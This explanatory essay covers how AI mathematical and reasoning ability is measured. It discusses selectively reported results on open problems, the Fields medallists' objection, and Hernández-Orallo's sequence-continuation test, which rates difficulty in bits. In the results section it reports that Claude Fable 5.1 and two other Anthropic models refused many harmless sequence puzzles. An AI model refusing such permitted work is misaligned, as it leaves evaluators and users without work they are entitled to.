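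Companies often publish only their successes, so readers can't calculate a success rate. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions, for less than $2,000 each, to ten problems that had seen no progress on their main result for at least ten years. Willison (2026) points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The model is extraordinary at such problems if OpenAI tried 20 in total, but it solves only 1% of them if OpenAI tried 1,000. Adamczewski and Bloom relay the mathematician Terence Tao's further criticism that the cost of such results and the amount of human guidance are often unclear.

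### The Riemann hypothesis

Generations of specialists failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that carried a $1 million prize, so lack of attention cannot explain why it remained unsolved. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported in September that an unreleased version of Claude had made a major improvement on decades-old work related to the hypothesis. AI proved it in November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) mentions the announcement of a Lean proof via Claude but defers discussion to the following week.

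Nobody had solved this problem in 167 years, and no exam question comes with comparable evidence that it is hard for people. But we can't calculate a success rate from one success, or tell whether Claude is better than a rival that didn't attempt the problem under the same conditions.

A scale based on human success rates also can't distinguish between problems that no one can solve. The share of people who succeed is zero, so the formula gives every such problem an infinite level, although some must be far harder than others.

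### The mathematicians' objection

On September 11, 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to using famous problems in this way. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that companies harm mathematics by treating these problems as a benchmark, because a solution is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

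The proxy has worked reasonably well for people because someone who solves a famous problem has usually developed ideas that others can learn and use elsewhere. But a machine can produce a correct proof before any person understands it. Adamczewski and Bloom say that mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" Astra's five solutions. To understand the disproof of problem 1, Bloom had to reinterpret it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points. Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 seem to contain three different arguments, but Bloom expects that even judging how many are different will take time.

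Solving problems is also only part of a mathematician's work, so a model could solve all 68 conjectures without being able to pose a question as good as any of them. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to come up with the statements of the key intermediate results than to prove them.

The objection limits what the ranking can support, but doesn't make it wrong. If two models attempt the same problems with the same budget, the one that solves more of them is better at solving such problems, whether or not people learn anything from its proofs. But a high place on FrontierMath Erdős is not evidence that a model can choose worthwhile problems or explain its results, and it is little evidence of how much the model contributes to mathematics.

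### Difficulty by construction

Open problems can't be ranked by difficulty until someone solves them. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by calculating each question's difficulty when creating it. The test taker has to continue sequences, as in many IQ tests. The test's creator generates each sequence from a rule and so knows how it continues, but the test taker sees only the sequence and has to find the rule.

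For example, the rule "the first letter of the chemical symbol of each element" produces H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F, N, N. The next five terms are M, A, S, P and S, from magnesium to sulphur. A model must give all five correctly to get the question right.

The difficulty measure, Kt, comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin. Imagine a computer that looks for the rule by trying every possible program, starting with the shortest. There are about 2^L programs that are L bits long. If the right one takes t steps to run, the whole search takes up to about 2^L × t steps. Taking the logarithm in base 2 turns this into a sum:

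Kt = the minimum, over all programs that give the right answer, of (length in bits + log₂ of running time).

A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a total of 20 + 10 = 30. A 12-bit program that needs 2²⁵ steps has a total of 12 + 25 = 37. If these are the only two programs that work, Kt is 30, because the longer program is so much faster. Each additional bit of Kt doubles the time the search could take.

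Hernández-Orallo replaces the computer with a small language model, called the reference model, and replaces programs with descriptions in English. The less probable a description is, according to the reference model after it reads the visible part of the sequence, the greater its length. If the model assigns "chemical" a probability of 1 in 1,024, that word adds 10 bits. If it then assigns "elements" a probability of 1 in 4, that adds 2 more, so the hint "chemical elements" is 12 bits long. The running time is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes to work out the answer. If it processes 512, that adds 9 bits, for a total of 21.

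A model given 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 can continue with 11 without a hint, so the description adds nothing to the difficulty and only the running time counts. The measure therefore accounts for common human knowledge, as the reference model learned it from text. A sequence based on the months of the year is easy because "months" is a likely word, even though listing the months from scratch would take many bits.

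### One defensible continuation

Any sequence can continue in many ways, so the test needs a rule for deciding when only one continuation is reasonable. For example, the next letter in a, b, b, c, c is c if the rule is "the nth letter n times", but d if the rule is "one a, then two of each later letter". The two rules are about equally simple, so Hernández-Orallo rejects this sequence.

A sequence passes if every rule that fits the visible terms, and is almost as simple as the simplest one, gives the same continuation. A rule is almost as simple if its extra complexity is less than adding an exception would require. Without that limit, someone could always propose a rule such as "the odd numbers, except that 12 comes next".

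Showing more terms of a sequence eliminates other rules that could explain it. After H, H, L, B, B, C, the rule might be to repeat those six letters forever. The seventh term, N, rules that out. The pipeline adds terms until no other simple rule fits. A complicated rule needs more visible terms because it has to be simpler than a list of them.

### Making and checking the questions

The questions go through several steps, almost all of them automatic:

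1. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model, writes rules on themes such as chess openings or the Beaufort wind scale. The prompts vary how many facts each rule uses and how many operations it applies to them.
2. The same model follows each rule several times. A rule survives only if the resulting sequences agree often enough.
3. Gemini looks for shorter versions of the rule and for rivals that continue the sequence differently. This determines how many terms to show.
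4. The reference model gets the visible terms with a hint and has to produce the hidden terms. If it succeeds, the question is certified, and the cheapest successful hint determines its difficulty.

The last step lets a weak model check questions it could not solve. Continuing a sequence can be fairly easy once the model is told the rule, even if finding the rule is extremely hard.

Of 151 sequences, 107 gave consistent results. With Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference, 71 had only one defensible continuation, and 51 of those were certified. With the smaller Qwen3-8B as the reference, only 32 were certified, because that model often could not follow the rules of the more complex questions even with a hint.

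### Results for twelve models

Twelve models, ranging from two small open models to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, then attempted each of the 51 certified questions three times. Across all models, the rank correlation between Kt and success was −0.79, so models usually did worse on questions with a higher calculated difficulty. For individual models, it ranged from −0.37 to −0.75. The overall correlation is much stronger than the 0.34 between DeepMath's difficulty ratings and models' errors, though the new test also covers a much wider range of difficulty, from trivial sequences to ones that almost no model solves.

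Simpler measures did nearly as well:

| Measure of difficulty | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Kt: cost of the hint plus logarithm of running time | −0.79 |
| Cost of the hint alone | −0.78 |
| Improbability of the visible terms | −0.68 |
| Running time alone | −0.65 |

Adding the running time to the length of the hint makes almost no difference to how well it predicts success. Even the improbability of the visible terms, which can be calculated without knowing the rule, predicts success fairly well. The results support the general idea that sequences with long descriptions are hard, but they don't show that Levin's formula is better than a simpler one.

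As on other scales, a model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, measured here in bits. GPT-5.6 Sol reached about 160 bits and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 about 87. For the ten models that both scales include, the correlation between these abilities and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index was 0.76. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.25 to 0.94.

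GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the sequences, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable leads by nearly five points on the Artificial Analysis index in OpenAI's table. Fable and two other Anthropic models refused so many sequences that Hernández-Orallo used versions in which another model could answer instead, which makes their places in the sequence ranking uncertain.

### What bits of difficulty mean

The method's main attraction is that it can order questions that no model can solve yet. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate falls to one third at 190 bits, while the hardest certified question is at 380 bits. Hernández-Orallo calls this range a "supra-intelligence window", where future models could outperform current ones.

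The window depends heavily on the reference model. With Qwen3-8B, there is no window, because the hardest certified question is at only 190 bits on that model's scale and GPT-5.6 Sol's rate would not fall to one third until 283 bits. With Microsoft's Phi-4, the window runs only from 178 to 187 bits. Even the wide window contains few questions, so several models that improved on GPT-5.6 Sol might be hard to tell apart.

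The questions rated hardest are also the most likely to have ratings that are too high, much as the questions that no model solves are the most likely to have wrong answer keys. Kt is defined by the best possible description, but the pipeline can only report the best one it found. If it missed a shortcut, the question is easier than its rating suggests.

Hernández-Orallo argues that bits form a ratio scale, with a true zero and equal steps, because each additional bit doubles the search time. But models don't search blindly. GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted success rate falls from two thirds at 129 bits to one third at 190, while a blind search would take about two billion billion times longer at 190 bits than at 129. The calculated search time therefore can't be close to the amount of work the model needs. The bits may still put questions in the right order, but I doubt that equal differences in bits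 represent equal differences in ability.

Gemini 3.6 Flash wrote the questions, generated the official sequences and took the test. If it consistently makes a factual mistake, the official continuation will be wrong, and other models will lose points for correct answers. Requiring the reference model to reproduce the hidden terms catches many such errors, but both models can make the same mistake.

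Nobody gave the questions to people, so an ability of 160 bits can't be compared with human ability. The questions are in English and draw mostly on Western culture, though a different reference model could change that.

The largest limitation is the type of task. Continuing a sequence means finding a hidden rule from complete information, and each answer is short. A model that does this well may still be poor at writing a proof, planning an experiment or noticing that a client has left out an important fact. Hernández-Orallo suggests small interactive games as a next step, applying the same measure to each game's solution. The games would test exploration and planning, but evaluators would still have to check that models that do well on them also do well at the work the evaluators care about.
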